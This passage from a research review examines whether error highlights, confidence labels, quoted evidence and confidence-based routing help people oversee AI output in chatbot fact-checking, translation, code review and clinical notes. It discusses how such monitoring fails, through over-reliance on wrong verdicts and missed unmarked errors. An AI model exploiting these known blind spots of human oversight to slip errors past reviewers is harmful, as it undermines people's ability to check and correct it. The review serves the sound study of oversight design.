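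The disclaimer was the only measure that improved appropriate reliance, and it did so only on the LSAT questions. The same disclaimer appeared with good and bad advice, so it gave no clue about which advice was wrong. Any benefit must have come from people thinking harder about the question. Highlights might work partly in the same way, so an experiment on highlights should include a group that sees only a general warning. Otherwise, researchers could credit an improvement to showing people where the error is when it came from reminding them to be careful.

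General warnings, however, had weak and mixed effects, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on whether people notice and act on AI errors. In one study, for example, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

### Highlights that show support

Highlights can also mark the facts that support an answer rather than possible errors. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models repeat a question with its key facts tagged, then tag the same facts in the solution. Software turned the tags into matching colours, so a reader could trace a number in the solution back to the question.

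The researchers tested the highlights on 63 students, who judged whether solutions to arithmetic and reading problems were right. The solutions came from a pool that was half right and half wrong. Each student judged ten, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes per solution.

| | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per solution | 62.4 seconds | 47.3 seconds |
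| Correct judgements of right solutions | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct judgements of wrong solutions | 72.2% | 54.8% |
| d′, from these averages | 1.39 | 1.14 |

Students with highlights worked about 24% faster, averaged over right and wrong solutions. They accepted more right solutions but also many more wrong ones. The drop in d′ suggests that they became slightly worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, as well as more trusting. Results varied widely between students, so the gain on right solutions could easily be due to chance. The loss on wrong solutions is about three times as large, so chance is a less likely explanation for it.

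Two of the solutions that students wrongly accepted suggest how this happens. One problem asked how many field goals a kicker made in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The model highlighted two and answered "2", but missed a third at the end of the passage. A student who checked only the highlighted facts would find nothing wrong. The other problem asked how much more money an organiser needs for a festival that costs 420, if a youth club pays a fifth of it and the organiser already has 90. The model highlighted the right facts and correctly worked out the club's share as 84, but never subtracted it, so it answered 330 instead of 246.

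A scoring rule may exaggerate the contrast. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues counted the solution as judged wrong. The students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. That would have raised their score on wrong solutions and lowered it on right ones, which is the pattern in the table. But if time-outs were equally common on right and wrong solutions, they would have lowered these students' d′, so they would not explain why it was higher.

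Nguyen and colleagues argue that the highlights would still help overall, because models are right more often than they are wrong. If M is the share of a model's answers that are right, a reader's expected accuracy is

M × (accuracy on right answers) + (1 − M) × (accuracy on wrong answers)

By this formula, readers with highlights do better overall if M is above about 75%. If 900 of 1,000 answers are right, readers with highlights would reject 140 right answers instead of 191, but accept 45 wrong ones instead of 28. Their overall accuracy would be 82%, compared with 78% without highlights. But a person who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%, so overall accuracy is a misleading measure for readers, as it is for detectors.

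### One label for the whole answer

Warren and colleagues tested labels that apply to a whole answer. They showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a single chatbot exchange about gardening, physics or medicine, in which the answer was either right or wrong. Some people saw a high or low confidence rating, shown as words, a percentage or a speech bubble. Others saw source icons, alone or with wording that expressed confidence or doubt, and a control group saw only the answer.

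People had trouble recognising the errors. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of wrong ones at 3.63, even though the wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and to start a blood pressure drug at five times the correct dose. Among people who saw an indication of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low.

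The effect of confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers, so it changed how suspicious people were but not how well they judged. The ratings could hardly have improved their judgment, because the researchers paired both levels of confidence with both right and wrong answers, so a low rating gave no information about whether an answer was false. The experiment therefore measures how strongly people respond to a label, not how much an accurate one would help them.

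Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on their trust. But their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points after a high confidence rating, compared with 0.41 after a low one. A label that often gives false reassurance could therefore make people less willing to use the system later.

Even an accurate percentage might mislead some readers. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One user thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, so they didn't need to. Another suggested putting the less certain parts in bold and asking readers to fact-check those.

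### Preferred displays are not always the most useful

People's preferences are easier to measure than their ability to catch errors. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024), 104 employees of a technology company rated different ways of marking one answer about Beyoncé's films. About half of the answer was wrong. For example, it dated *The Fighting Temptations* to 2002 and *Austin Powers in Goldmember* to 2003, but the source had those years reversed.

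The researchers wrote the answer and assigned the scores by hand, then showed the scores for individual words or for phrases. One design coloured all the text on a scale from red to green, another coloured only the parts with low scores, and a third added the numeric scores.

More participants preferred marks on phrases (53%) than marks on words (27%). Their favourite design coloured every phrase. All six designs raised trust in the system, from an average of 2.6 out of 7 for plain text to between 3.2 and 3.6.

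The preference for phrases did not extend to ratings of trust and ease of checking. Average trust was slightly higher for the three word designs than for the three phrase designs. The highest rating for ease of checking also went to a word design, the one that coloured only low-scoring words, which scored 4.9 out of 7 compared with 4.3 for plain text. The differences among the six designs on both ratings were not statistically significant, so they do not favour either words or phrases.

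Do and colleagues did not measure whether people found more errors. Everyone saw the plain version first and then the same answer with each type of mark, so they may already have known where the errors were by the later designs, which could have made checking seem easier. The scores were also accurate, and people might feel differently about a display that often marked correct text.

In studies that measured both, people's opinions of highlights did not always match their performance. In the SUV experiment, highlights roughly doubled accuracy on the difficult pair, but people did not rate the tool as significantly more reliable or pleasant to use. The average rating for the search experience was 3.7 out of 5 with red and green highlights and 4.2 with plain text, although this difference could be due to chance. A developer who chose the display with the best ratings might therefore reject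 one that helped people avoid errors.

### The missing test of a probe

Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in their review, three of which tested some form of highlighting. None of the 18 showed people the output of an activation probe, so they provide no direct evidence on whether an accurate probe would make readers more accurate.

The share of errors that readers catch depends on what they check as well as on the probe's recall. Suppose a probe marks 70% of the false entities in an answer, and readers check half of the marks, close to the follow-up rate in the SUV experiment. Even if every check succeeds, the marks lead readers to only 35% of the errors. If the same readers would have caught 40% without help, they must also catch at least a sixth of the unmarked errors to do as well as before. They might not if they assume that unmarked text is correct.

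A good experiment would give several groups the same answers, with about as many errors as the model makes in ordinary use. One group would see no marks, another a general warning, a third the probe's marks, and a fourth the same number of marks on randomly chosen entities. If readers had a higher d′ with the probe's marks than with random ones, the benefit would come from where the probe placed its marks, not just from having something to check. The researchers would also need to report separately how many marked and unmarked errors each group caught, because a gain on marked errors could hide a loss on unmarked ones.

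## Do highlights help professionals correct translations and code?

Translators and programmers often correct a machine's draft, so researchers can test highlights in work that people already do. Software can also log every change, so researchers can see whether a person edited a marked word, left it alone or fixed an unmarked error. Studies of people judging chatbot answers mostly record only whether they accepted the answer. In the translation and programming experiments, translators with highlights corrected more of the serious errors that researchers had planted, and one kind of highlight helped programmers work faster. But most translators saw no benefit, and marking the words to which a model assigned the lowest probability did not measurably help programmers.

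### Four groups of translators

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) worked with 42 professional translators in *QE4PE*. An open translation model first translated biomedical abstracts and social media posts from English into Italian and Dutch. For each language, 12 translators corrected the model's translations in the main task, which covered 325 short passages. Three others had corrected the passages beforehand, and six more assessed a sample of the final versions.

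The 24 translators in the main task first did a warm-up, which the researchers used to measure their speed. Each condition then received one fast, one average and one slow translator per language. One group worked without highlights, and the others saw one of three kinds:

- **Model uncertainty.** The translation model scored its own words ten times with random parts of the network switched off. Software marked the words whose probability varied most.
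- **A trained tagger.** XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on human error annotations, compared the source with the translation and marked the spans it classified as wrong.
- **Consensus.** Software marked text that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed. The researchers intended this as the best case for automatic marks.

The second kind comes from a span tagger, so this experiment tests a real detector with people. But the tagger detects translation errors, which include clumsy style as well as false content.

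The three kinds of highlight marked quite different text, overlapping by only 15% to 39%. Judged against the consensus, the uncertainty highlights were more accurate than the tagger's, with an average precision of 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, compared with 0.16 and 0.19. But this comparison favours the uncertainty method, which the researchers chose partly because it did well on these translations. Even a single translator from the group that produced the consensus scored only about 0.54.

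### Marks that find problems and marks that provoke edits

When a translator changes a highlighted word, the highlight may have marked a real problem, or it may have led the translator to change an acceptable word. The edit log looks the same in both cases, so a poor detector could seem accurate because translators changed the words it highlighted.

Sarti and colleagues separated the two effects by laying each set of highlights over the edits of translators who had worked without any. If those translators also changed the marked words, the marks probably covered real problems. The researchers then calculated a ratio:

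Λ = P(edit | highlighted) / P(edit | not highlighted)

The ratio is the share of highlighted characters that translators changed, divided by the share of other characters they changed. Italian translators who saw the consensus highlights changed 37% of the highlighted characters and 8% of the rest, a ratio of 4.6. Those who saw no highlights changed 18% of the same characters and 3% of the rest, a ratio of 6.0.

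| Highlights | Italian, marks visible | Italian, laid over unaided edits | Dutch, marks visible | Dutch, laid over unaided edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 4.6 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Model uncertainty | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Trained tagger | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Random words | – | 1.2 | – | 1.1 |

All three kinds of highlight matched the edits of translators working without highlights better than random marks did, so they tended to cover text that translators would have changed anyway. But Italian translators who saw highlights changed 12% to 16% of all characters, compared with 5% for those who didn't. They also made more changes outside the highlights. In text that the tagger had left unmarked, they changed 14% of characters when its highlights were visible, compared with 4% for translators without highlights.

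The Dutch results showed the opposite. Translators who saw the consensus marks changed 26% of the highlighted text, about the same as the 28% changed by unaided translators, but they changed only 6% of the rest, compared with 11% for the unaided group. They may have assumed that unmarked text was correct.

Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may explain the contrast between the two languages. Individual editing habits are at least as likely to explain it, because each group had only three people. The three Dutch translators without highlights changed 7%, 18% and 32% of the social media text. Replacing the heaviest editor with someone more typical could have removed much of the difference between the groups.

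### Speed, remaining errors and opinions

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. People who were fast in the warm-up stayed fast in the main task, whichever highlights they saw. The translators who saw highlights also did a later task without them. Compared with that task, two-thirds of them had been slower with highlights on biomedical text, by up to a factor of two, and two-thirds had been faster on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. This may be because checking the terminology when a medical term is marked takes a long time, while awkward phrasing in a post is quick to fix. However, the later task contained only two biomedical documents.

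The paper also reports that highlights made Italian translators faster. This is hard to reconcile with its statistical model of editing time, which has positive terms for Italian translators with highlights. Positive terms would mean that they took longer.

The assessors then counted the errors left in a random sample of passages. These are the averages per translator:

| Version | Italian, major errors | Italian, minor errors | Dutch, major errors | Dutch, minor errors |
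|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited translation | 55 | 95 | 39 | 95 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 79 | 24 | 77 |
| Model uncertainty | 42 | 77 | 18 | 66 |
| Trained tagger | 28 | 71 | 30 | 104 |
| Consensus | 6 | 38 | 32 | 88 |

Translations corrected with the consensus marks had by far the fewest major errors in Italian but the most in Dutch. The uncertainty marks showed the opposite pattern. Nothing about the marks explains this reversal, so differences between individual translators or assessors probably account for much of it.

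The clearest evidence in favour of highlights comes from 13 critical errors that the researchers planted in the translations. For example, they removed the "no" from "no significant differences", swapped numbers and replaced the enzyme alkaline phosphatase with protein kinase.

| Condition | Planted errors with a mark | Planted errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% |
| Model uncertainty | 100% | 60% |
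| Trained tagger | 62% | 60% |
| Consensus | 65% | 63% |

The 16 to 20% gain given in the paper is in percentage points. All three groups with highlights did better than the group without, which makes a real benefit more plausible. But each percentage comes from six translators, three per language. If one of them had corrected all 13 errors instead of half, the group's result would have risen by about 8 points. Planted errors are also more clear-cut than many errors a translation model makes by itself.

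Translators had a lower opinion of the highlights. Most found them reasonably accurate but not useful for speed or quality, even the consensus marks. Most also said the highlights did not help them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results on planted errors suggest they sometimes did. One called the marks "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some noticed unmarked errors and decided to ignore the highlights and check every sentence.

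Highlights are little help to people who can't judge whether a marked word is wrong, though people who can't read the translation might seem to need them more. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) showed marks from the same tagger to English speakers with little Spanish, who had to decide whether Spanish translations were safe to share. Of the four aids tested, only the highlights did not significantly improve decisions.

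### Accurate marks and useful marks

A mark is accurate if it covers an error. It is useful if the person is more likely to correct the error because of it. For a single error, the gain is

P(corrected with the mark) − P(corrected without highlights)

Two examples from the planted errors show how much the benefit of highlights can vary. In one, the researchers translated the title *The Last of Us* literally instead of leaving it in English. The share of translators who corrected it rose from 83% without highlights to 100% with uncertainty highlights. In the other, the researchers planted two wrong acronyms, and the share rose from 0% to 50%. The uncertainty highlights covered all of these errors in both languages, so accuracy measures would score the highlights equally in both examples, even though the gain was about three times as large for the acronyms.

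Comparing highlights with the edits people made without them is a good way to find out whether people would have changed the marked text anyway, but it undervalues marks on errors that people tend to miss. No unaided translator fixed the acronyms, so this method counts the marks on them as false alarms.

The consensus marks have a similar weakness. They cover only text that at least two of three translators changed, so they leave out any error that most of the translators overlooked. They are a best case for predicting what translators will edit, but not for finding the errors translators most need help with. This may be one reason they were hardly better than the automatic marks on the planted errors.

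Translators may not correct a serious error even when it is marked. The uncertainty highlights covered every planted error, yet translators left 40% of the errors in place. Only two of the six translators who saw these highlights restored the missing "no", compared with three of the six who saw no highlights. To correct a marked error, a translator has to take the mark seriously, compare the passage with the source and recognise what is wrong.

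Highlights may also make people less careful with unmarked text. All six unaided translators removed a planted addition that was not in the source, but only three of the six who used the tagger did. The tagger had not marked it in either language. The difference could be chance, since it involves one error and very few people, but a detector's accuracy score would not reveal this kind of loss.

### How accurate a tagger would need to be

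An earlier experiment suggested that highlights start to help translators once they are accurate enough. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) asked 16 professional translators and one student to correct 32 German translations of Wikipedia sentences. Colours from red to green showed whether each word was likely to need changing. Some colours came from a real tagger with an F1 of 0.635, and the rest came from simulated taggers, which the researchers made by adding mistakes to the correct labels, aiming for F1 scores of 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95.

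On a nine-point helpfulness scale, the average ratings for the four levels of accuracy were 1.5, 3.25, 7 and 8. Translators also worked faster with more accurate marks, although the difference between the top two levels was not significant. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that a tagger needs an F1 of at least about 0.8.

That threshold is a rough estimate, since the researchers didn't test 0.8 itself. Everyone saw marks on every sentence, so the study can't show that even the best marks were better than none. The simulated levels are also uncertain, because the formula for adding mistakes, if applied as printed, would mislabel nearly a third of nouns at the supposed 0.95 level.

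The evidence on translation quality is partly circular. The simulated marks showed which words differed from a reference translation, and the researchers measured quality by closeness to that same reference. Translators who followed the marks would score well even if they replaced a good word with an equally good one. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend having people assess quality.

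The low ratings for the consensus marks in the later experiment also cast doubt on the idea of a simple threshold. One difference between the studies is that participants in the 2021 study saw all four levels and could compare good marks with bad ones, while translators in the later study's main task saw only one kind, so they had to judge whether it was worth having at all.

### Marking the code that programmers will change

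Programmers have an advantage over translators because they can run a program to check whether an edit fixed it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers up to ten minutes for each of three short Python tasks. Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, had already written a solution with errors for each task. Every participant did one task without highlights, one with highlights on tokens Codex gave a low probability, and one with highlights on tokens people were likely to edit.

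To find the likely edits, the researchers had asked nine other programmers to correct the solutions, with six working on each. They highlighted the tokens that at least four of the six had changed. They set the probability threshold so that both methods marked about 200 characters in total. This meant any difference in the results was due to where the marks were rather than how much text they covered.

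| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, minutes | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Marked tokens that people changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Same tokens changed without highlights | – | 23% | 47% |

Marks on improbable tokens gave no measurable benefit over plain code. People were significantly faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on improbable tokens (p = 0.003), but the evidence that they were faster than with no highlights was weaker (p = 0.066). The time limit probably made the difference look smaller, because it cut off 44% of attempts with marks on likely edits and 70% in the other two conditions. The differences in test results could be due to chance.

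The last two rows of the table show the same kind of comparison as the translation study. Programmers changed many of the likely-edit tokens even without highlights, so those marks covered real problems. Highlighting these tokens raised the share that programmers changed by 18 percentage points, while highlighting improbable tokens raised the share of those changed by only 3 points. People evidently didn't change code just because it was highlighted. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that a mark has to suggest a change that a programmer might reasonably want to make.

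In code, as in prose, a word may have a low probability only because there were several good options, such as names for a new variable. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, the probability marks fell on correct words such as "class", "if" and "return". The edit marks covered only a "0" that the program wrongly added to every result.

The same task also shows the danger of relying on good marks. Deleting the "0" was enough to pass every test, but the program still failed in a special case that the tests didn't cover. The code for that case was missing, so there was no token to mark. Three of the nine people with edit marks submitted the incomplete program, a similar share to the other conditions. But they did so after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with probability marks. The edit marks may have led them to stop sooner, but there were too few participants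 to be sure. In interviews, several participants said they assumed unmarked code was correct.

The edit marks in this study were unusually good because they came from people who had corrected the same code. A commercial tool would have to predict edits to new code, perhaps from records of how users changed earlier suggestions. It would also learn only from the errors that programmers notice, so if users regularly missed a security flaw, it would learn to leave that flaw unmarked.

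The translators' consensus marks were made in nearly the same way as the programmers', but did not consistently speed up the translators' work. One likely reason is that the programmers' tasks had a few definite faults and tests that showed when most of them were fixed, whereas translators have to read every sentence anyway, and even good translators may disagree about whether a sentence needs changing.

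### Newer tools for code review and clinical notes

AI systems now write so much code that human reviewers can't read all of it closely. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool at Meta that ranks the parts of a code change most in need of human attention. The researchers tested it on 208 changes in which human reviewers had found real problems. In about 10% of them, at least one of the tool's top five marks was in the right place, compared with 3% for an existing AI reviewer at the company.

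The tool flagged 58% of these faulty changes as needing some comment, compared with 24% for the existing reviewer. But if the tool's published overall score is a simple average, it also commented on about 38% of the 90 clean changes in the test, compared with 5% for the existing reviewer. Much of the improvement would then come from commenting more often.

Meta's new process also lets programmers submit some changes without a colleague reviewing them first. If the tool marks no code, and a separate check finds that the change matches the programmer's request, the programmer can confirm that the change is correct and submit it. But the tool found nothing worth a comment in about 42% of the faulty changes in the test. Maddila and colleagues know of no defects from self-reviewed changes so far, but programmers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The researchers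 did not separately test whether the marks help reviewers find errors.

Clinicians also correct machine drafts, and their edits may be a better source of labels than translators' edits. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, eight coders examined AI-drafted notes from 200 medical encounters and found that clinicians mostly changed clinical facts, such as orders for tests (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Stylistic changes were much less common (7.2%), so a model trained to predict these edits would learn more about factual errors than about stylistic preferences.

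*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical records, says that omissions may be particularly hard for clinicians to find. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by marking the source as well as the summary. It puts red flags on summary sentences that the source may not support, and blue flags on important source sentences that the summary may have left out.

In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians detected 60.3% of omissions with a tool's flags, up from 50.4% without them, and reviews took no longer. The total share of omissions identified during reviews with flags was 79.0%, but that figure apparently also counts omissions that the tool flagged and the clinician did not report, so 60.3% is the better measure of how much the flags helped people. For summaries of hospital stays, the tool flagged an average of 62% of the sentences in the source, which leaves clinicians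 with most of the record still to read.

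## Should an overseer see the flag, the evidence or both?

A mark on "1876" shows an overseer where to look but not what is wrong. A tool could also supply a source that gives 1867, an explanation of the conflict, or a verdict with a confidence score. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind compared these kinds of help by asking people to check facts in chatbot answers.

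### Sending doubtful cases to people

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned a Gemini model as an AI checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, copies relevant quotes, explains what they imply about each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the runs that broke the required format, and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence is the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

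The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers, who were not selected for skill at checking facts, were right on 75.1%, although they could search the web too. A majority vote among the workers who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%.

But people did better than the checker on sentences where its runs disagreed. The researchers therefore tried a routing rule that accepts the checker's verdict if its confidence is above 62% and otherwise uses the workers' majority vote. For example, if 21 of 33 valid runs call a sentence accurate (64%), the checker's verdict stands, but if only 20 do (61%), the workers' vote decides.

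The rule sent 280 sentences to people, whose majority vote was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the checker. Sending these sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3% and cut the number of mistakes from about 236 with the checker alone to about 205. When people could see the evidence the checker had found, accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3% and mistakes fell to about 167.

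Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the rule look slightly better than it is. The rule also can't correct mistakes the checker makes confidently. Based on the published percentages, about 125 of the checker's 236 mistakes were among the 1,638 sentences that no person would see. Even perfect human ratings of the other 280 sentences would have raised accuracy to only about 93.5%.

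### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

To find out which kind of help worked best on the doubtful sentences, the researchers gave nine groups different parts of the checker's output and a tenth group nothing. Each group had about 72 people. These are the accuracies of individual ratings for five of the groups:

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
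| Nothing from the checker | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above, with reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The figure of about 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other two in its row.

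Evidence, meaning search results with selected quotes, was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). With nine comparisons against the same baseline, one result this strong could be due to chance. A real effect is more plausible because evidence clearly helped where the checker was right (p = 0.009) and did no measurable harm where the checker was wrong.

One likely reason is that quotes can be accurate even when the checker draws the wrong conclusion from them. The software accepted only quotes that matched the search results word for word. If the checker quotes a biography that gives 1867 but still accepts 1876, a person who sees only the quote can catch the mistake.

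Adding the reasoning and verdict helped people more when the checker was right, but did about as much harm when it was wrong. In those cases people over-relied on the checker and did worse than they would have alone. They also over-relied on it when they saw a verdict and a confidence score without evidence. The confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, so showing a low score was not enough to make people suitably cautious. Repeated warnings that the output could be misleading were not enough either. Offering to double the hourly pay of people who got at least 80% right also did not reduce over-reliance.

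The opposing arguments did not cause over-reliance, but they did not help either. They contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help, and people may have ignored them.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023) also found that wrong verdicts can mislead people, in an experiment with news headlines. Seeing ChatGPT's verdicts lowered people's belief by about 13% in true headlines that it had judged false. Belief rose by about 9% in false headlines when ChatGPT expressed uncertainty about them.

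### Practice removes the benefit

Jain and colleagues later ran more experiments with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Without help, the workers were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 doubtful ones, slightly more than the less practised group had scored with evidence.

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. The checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

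These results make the earlier figure of 91.3% harder to interpret. The run that produced it was open to people who had already taken part, but the researchers compared its result with that of the first group, which had less practice. In the later wave, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence. About half of the apparent two-point gain from evidence may therefore have come from practice. This comparison is rough because the later wave collected fewer ratings per sentence and so gained less from majority voting.

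A professional overseer probably resembles the practised workers more than the new ones, so the checker's quotes may add little to what they would find themselves. A stronger checker might find sources that the overseer would miss, but its verdicts would probably also be more persuasive when wrong.

### Evidence alongside a verdict

People who see a verdict may still read the evidence, especially if it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two source documents that people could open in the same window. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, and another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty. People then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

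Participants used 73.4% of the correct verdicts and 35.7% of the incorrect ones, and the explanations made no significant difference. Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies the researchers cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked links to outside sources. An overseer is therefore more likely to read a passage shown beside the claim than one behind a link.

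The explanations replaced some of this reading. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

Everyone in this experiment saw a verdict, so it can't show whether evidence alone would have worked better. People can also misjudge evidence. The researchers had removed the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

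### What carries over to marks on words

In both fact-checking experiments, people judged whole sentences or claims, without marks on individual words. A highlight on "1876" is a kind of verdict, because it implies that the year is probably wrong. If darker shades stand for higher scores, the highlight also conveys confidence. Such a graded highlight is closest to the DeepMind condition that showed a verdict and a confidence score without evidence, which caused over-reliance. A verdict alone did no statistically significant harm, so a plain highlight may be safer than a graded one.

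Readers can treat highlights as a verdict even when the highlights are not meant to mark errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that students accepted more wrong solutions when colours marked the supporting facts. But unlike a verdict on a whole sentence, a mark also shows which part is in doubt.

The finding about evidence is easier to apply to span taggers than to probes. A tagger that compares the answer with a biography can display the line that gives 1867. A probe produces only a score, so a developer would have to add a search for sources on the marked claim. The display could then show the quote next to "1876" without any reasoning or percentage. This seems the most promising way to combine a flag with evidence, but none of these experiments tested it.

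### A limited number of checks

When overseers can't check everything, marks may be most useful for deciding what to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 people, who imagined they were preparing AI-written background material for a teammate. They were allowed five checks per text, and most often used them to consult Wikipedia.

Each person worked on two texts. In one, every sentence had a label of low, medium or high support. For the other, they used U-Lens, a tool that highlights suspect words, sentences and relations between statements. It also lists them in order of priority and explains what might be wrong with each.

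The labels and most of the highlights came from the same classifier, which estimates the probability that a piece of text is supported. It uses signals from the model that wrote the text. The priority score is

S = 1 − P(supported)

If the classifier gives "1876" a 30% chance of being supported, "1876" gets a priority of 0.7. Relations between statements have no such score, so U-Lens ranks them by how confident a language model is that the statements conflict.

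With U-Lens, people used an average of 0.13 of their five checks on text that contained no error, compared with 1.75 with the sentence labels. They also finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29. But their judgements of the text they checked were not significantly more accurate, at 72.5% with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels.

By these figures, about 97% of the checks with U-Lens were on real errors. Someone who called every checked item wrong would have been right far more often than the participants, who often checked a real error and failed to recognize it. Some may have called an item unverifiable because they found no source that settled it. Better evidence might solve this problem, which better marks can't.

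U-Lens differed from the labels in several ways, so the saving could have come from the finer marks, the ranking or the explanations. Mei and colleagues also left out nearly error-free texts, where more of the marks would have been false alarms. Every participant saw some indication of uncertainty, so the study doesn't show how either display compares with plain text.

### Using the scores without showing them

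If readers treat highlights as verdicts, a developer could hide the scores from them and use the scores only to choose or order the checks. Software could pick the ten claims with the highest scores, find a source for each, and ask a person whether the source supports the claim. Software could also do some of the checks. *SpanUQ* suggests passing scores for individual spans to a verifier or another AI agent, which would examine the uncertain claims.

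The developer would have to decide which scores should lead to a human check. The DeepMind rule sends people the cases where the checker is unsure and accepts its confident verdicts of "true" or "false". Suppose a well-calibrated detector gives "1876" a 95% chance of being false and "Warsaw" a 50% chance. The DeepMind rule would record the year as false and send the city to a person, whereas a highlight display would mark the year most strongly.

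The DeepMind rule suits an overseer who needs labels, for instance to measure how often a model is wrong. It is less suitable for someone who has to correct the answer, because they would still need to look up the right year. The rule will also make the results worse unless people are more accurate than the detector on the cases they receive.

Even when the scores are hidden, people who know that they receive only suspicious claims may come to expect errors. Adding some randomly chosen claims would weaken that expectation and show how many errors the detector misses. In the DeepMind data, the checker was wrong on about 7.6% of the sentences that it rated confidently, so checking 200 of them at random would have revealed about 15 mistakes.

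### Errors outside the marks

Marks save time only if people spend less time on unmarked text, and they may then miss errors there that they would otherwise have caught. Some U-Lens users were aware of this risk. One said of an error in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time checking whether the tool had missed anything. Six of the 18 users worried that going from mark to mark would fragment their reading or weaken their grasp of the whole text.

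Mei and colleagues did not measure how many unmarked errors people missed. In other experiments, some translators and programmers said they trusted unmarked text and others said they deliberately rechecked it, but those experiments were too small to measure the effect reliably.

The best direct evidence comes from breast cancer screening, where software can mark suspicious areas on X-ray images. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites laboratory studies in which people were more likely to miss a cancer if the software failed to mark it than if they had no software. The marks attracted attention even when researchers told people to ignore them.

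Patterson and Kunar tested whether replacing the marks with a message beside the image would solve the problem. Their 152 participants, who were not medical experts, each viewed 300 images, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so only 18% of its warnings were right. A token detector's warnings can easily be wrong this often when errors are rare.

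Overall, people still missed more of the cancers that the software had not flagged than of those it had. The difference was larger when unflagged images carried the message "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" than when they had no message. In one of the four versions, people instead missed more of the cancers flagged as "Cancer Likely" than of the unflagged ones, and the researchers could not explain why. No group worked without the software, so the experiment can't show whether the messages made people miss more cancers than they would have unaided.

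If readers respond to text in a similar way, colouring reliable words green is riskier than marking only the suspect ones, because green explicitly marks a word as safe. Yet the employees Do and colleagues surveyed preferred a display that coloured every phrase. Green also did no visible harm in the SUV experiment, where it seldom appeared on a wrong figure.

Radiologists usually examine an image without the software's marks, then turn them on and look again. In laboratory tests that Patterson and Kunar cite, this order led to better detection than showing the marks from the start. An overseer could likewise read an answer without marks and note any doubts before turning the marks on. This should make the overseer less likely to neglect unmarked text, but it would take much of the time the marks were meant to save. It is therefore more practical for a legal brief than for thousands of routine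 answers.
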